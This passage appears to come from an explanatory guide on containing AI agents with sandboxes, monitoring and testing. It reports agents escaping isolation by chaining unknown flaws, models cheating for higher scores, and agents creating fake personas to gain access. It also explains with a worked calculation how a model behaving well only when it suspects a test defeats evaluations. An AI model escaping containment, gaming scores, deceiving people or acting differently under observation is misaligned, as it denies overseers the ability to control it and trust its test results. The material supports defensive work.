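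The project has scored 26 products, mostly from their documentation, and provides a program for checking the claims on a running sandbox. According to TechRadar, the project doesn't cover what happens after a sandbox fails, such as cancelling credentials, or how quickly an alert reaches a person. The scale is still a good way to find a weak layer, as long as the developer follows it with an actual test.

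### Whether a sandbox can be enough

Researchers disagree about how far stronger sandboxes can replace trust in the model. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as completely untrusted, because they don't expect models to become resistant to manipulation in the foreseeable future. On this view, an agent's security should hold even if an attacker controls everything the model writes.

The opposing worry is that capable agents will keep finding ways to escape their isolation, so developers also have to make them behave well. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that the AI safety community has largely seen the recent incidents as a crisis for *alignment*, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. They place their own view between that community's and that of cybersecurity researchers.

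In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer, sets out to judge other people's arguments in the dispute. Green's account of the OpenAI incident contains evidence for both sides. An internal team saw an agent posting to the message board in late May and did nothing about it. When OpenAI later rebuilt the package service, it left a Linux flaw unpatched that had been public for weeks. Better maintenance and monitoring could have ended the incident much earlier. But the agents had also combined several previously unknown flaws, which routine patching would not have fixed.

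Relying on the model's conduct also has problems. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks none of the proposed remedies can be counted on yet. If he is right, even people who doubt that sandboxes are enough have a reason to invest in them.

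No sandbox can prevent every misuse of the access an agent needs. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, gives the example of a gym's agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could change. Tighter authorization would fix that case, because a program can check who owns a reservation. A check that distinguishes a correct code change from a malicious one is much harder to write.

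Agents can also do harm by deceiving people. The Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that in security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents created fake online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies. A network rule can block an agent from contacting people, but it has to allow that contact if the agent's job is to write to them.

Anthropic separates the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. It says training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents gain skills and access. By May 2026, the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

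Whether a sandbox is enough therefore depends on the worst thing an agent can do with the access its job requires, and on whether someone can catch it in time. A's worst permitted action is probably a malicious code change, which the developer can reject before using the code. With the sandbox and a careful review, the developer can then rely fairly little on A behaving well. An agent that repairs live servers, however, may cause an outage before anyone sees the command. Its operator can narrow its access, require approval for some commands and prepare backups, but will still depend partly on how the model behaves.

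### When the model suspects a test

Good behavior in a test is useful evidence only if the model would behave the same way in real work. If it behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, the results will make it look safer than it is.

For example, suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is unreliable, meaning that it would misuse its access in half of its tasks when it doesn't suspect a test. A reliable model never would. The developer then runs 20 independent tests and sees no misuse. An unreliable model that suspects 90% of tests would behave well in any one of them with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and in all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Updating the original 10% gives these results:

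| Tests an unreliable model suspects | Chance of 20 clean runs if it is unreliable | Chance that it is unreliable after 20 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 1 in a million | About 1 in 9 million |
| 90% | 36% | 3.8% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

In the last case, the developer has learned nothing, and more runs of the same kind wouldn't help. The Wilson interval can't correct for this either, because it only estimates how often the model misbehaves under test conditions.

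Misconduct in a test is more informative than good conduct, because the model misbehaved even though it may have suspected that someone was watching. It is still imperfect evidence, since a model might break a rule because it assumes the test has no real consequences.

A could easily recognize the acceptance test from a tiny project, a file called `dummy_key` or a tampered test that is too convenient. The scripted part of the test doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't involve a model. For the rest, the developer should use a copy of the real repository, bugs from its history and the same prompt and tools that A will normally have. Logs from A's ordinary work are also useful if the proxy and launcher keep them where A can't change them.
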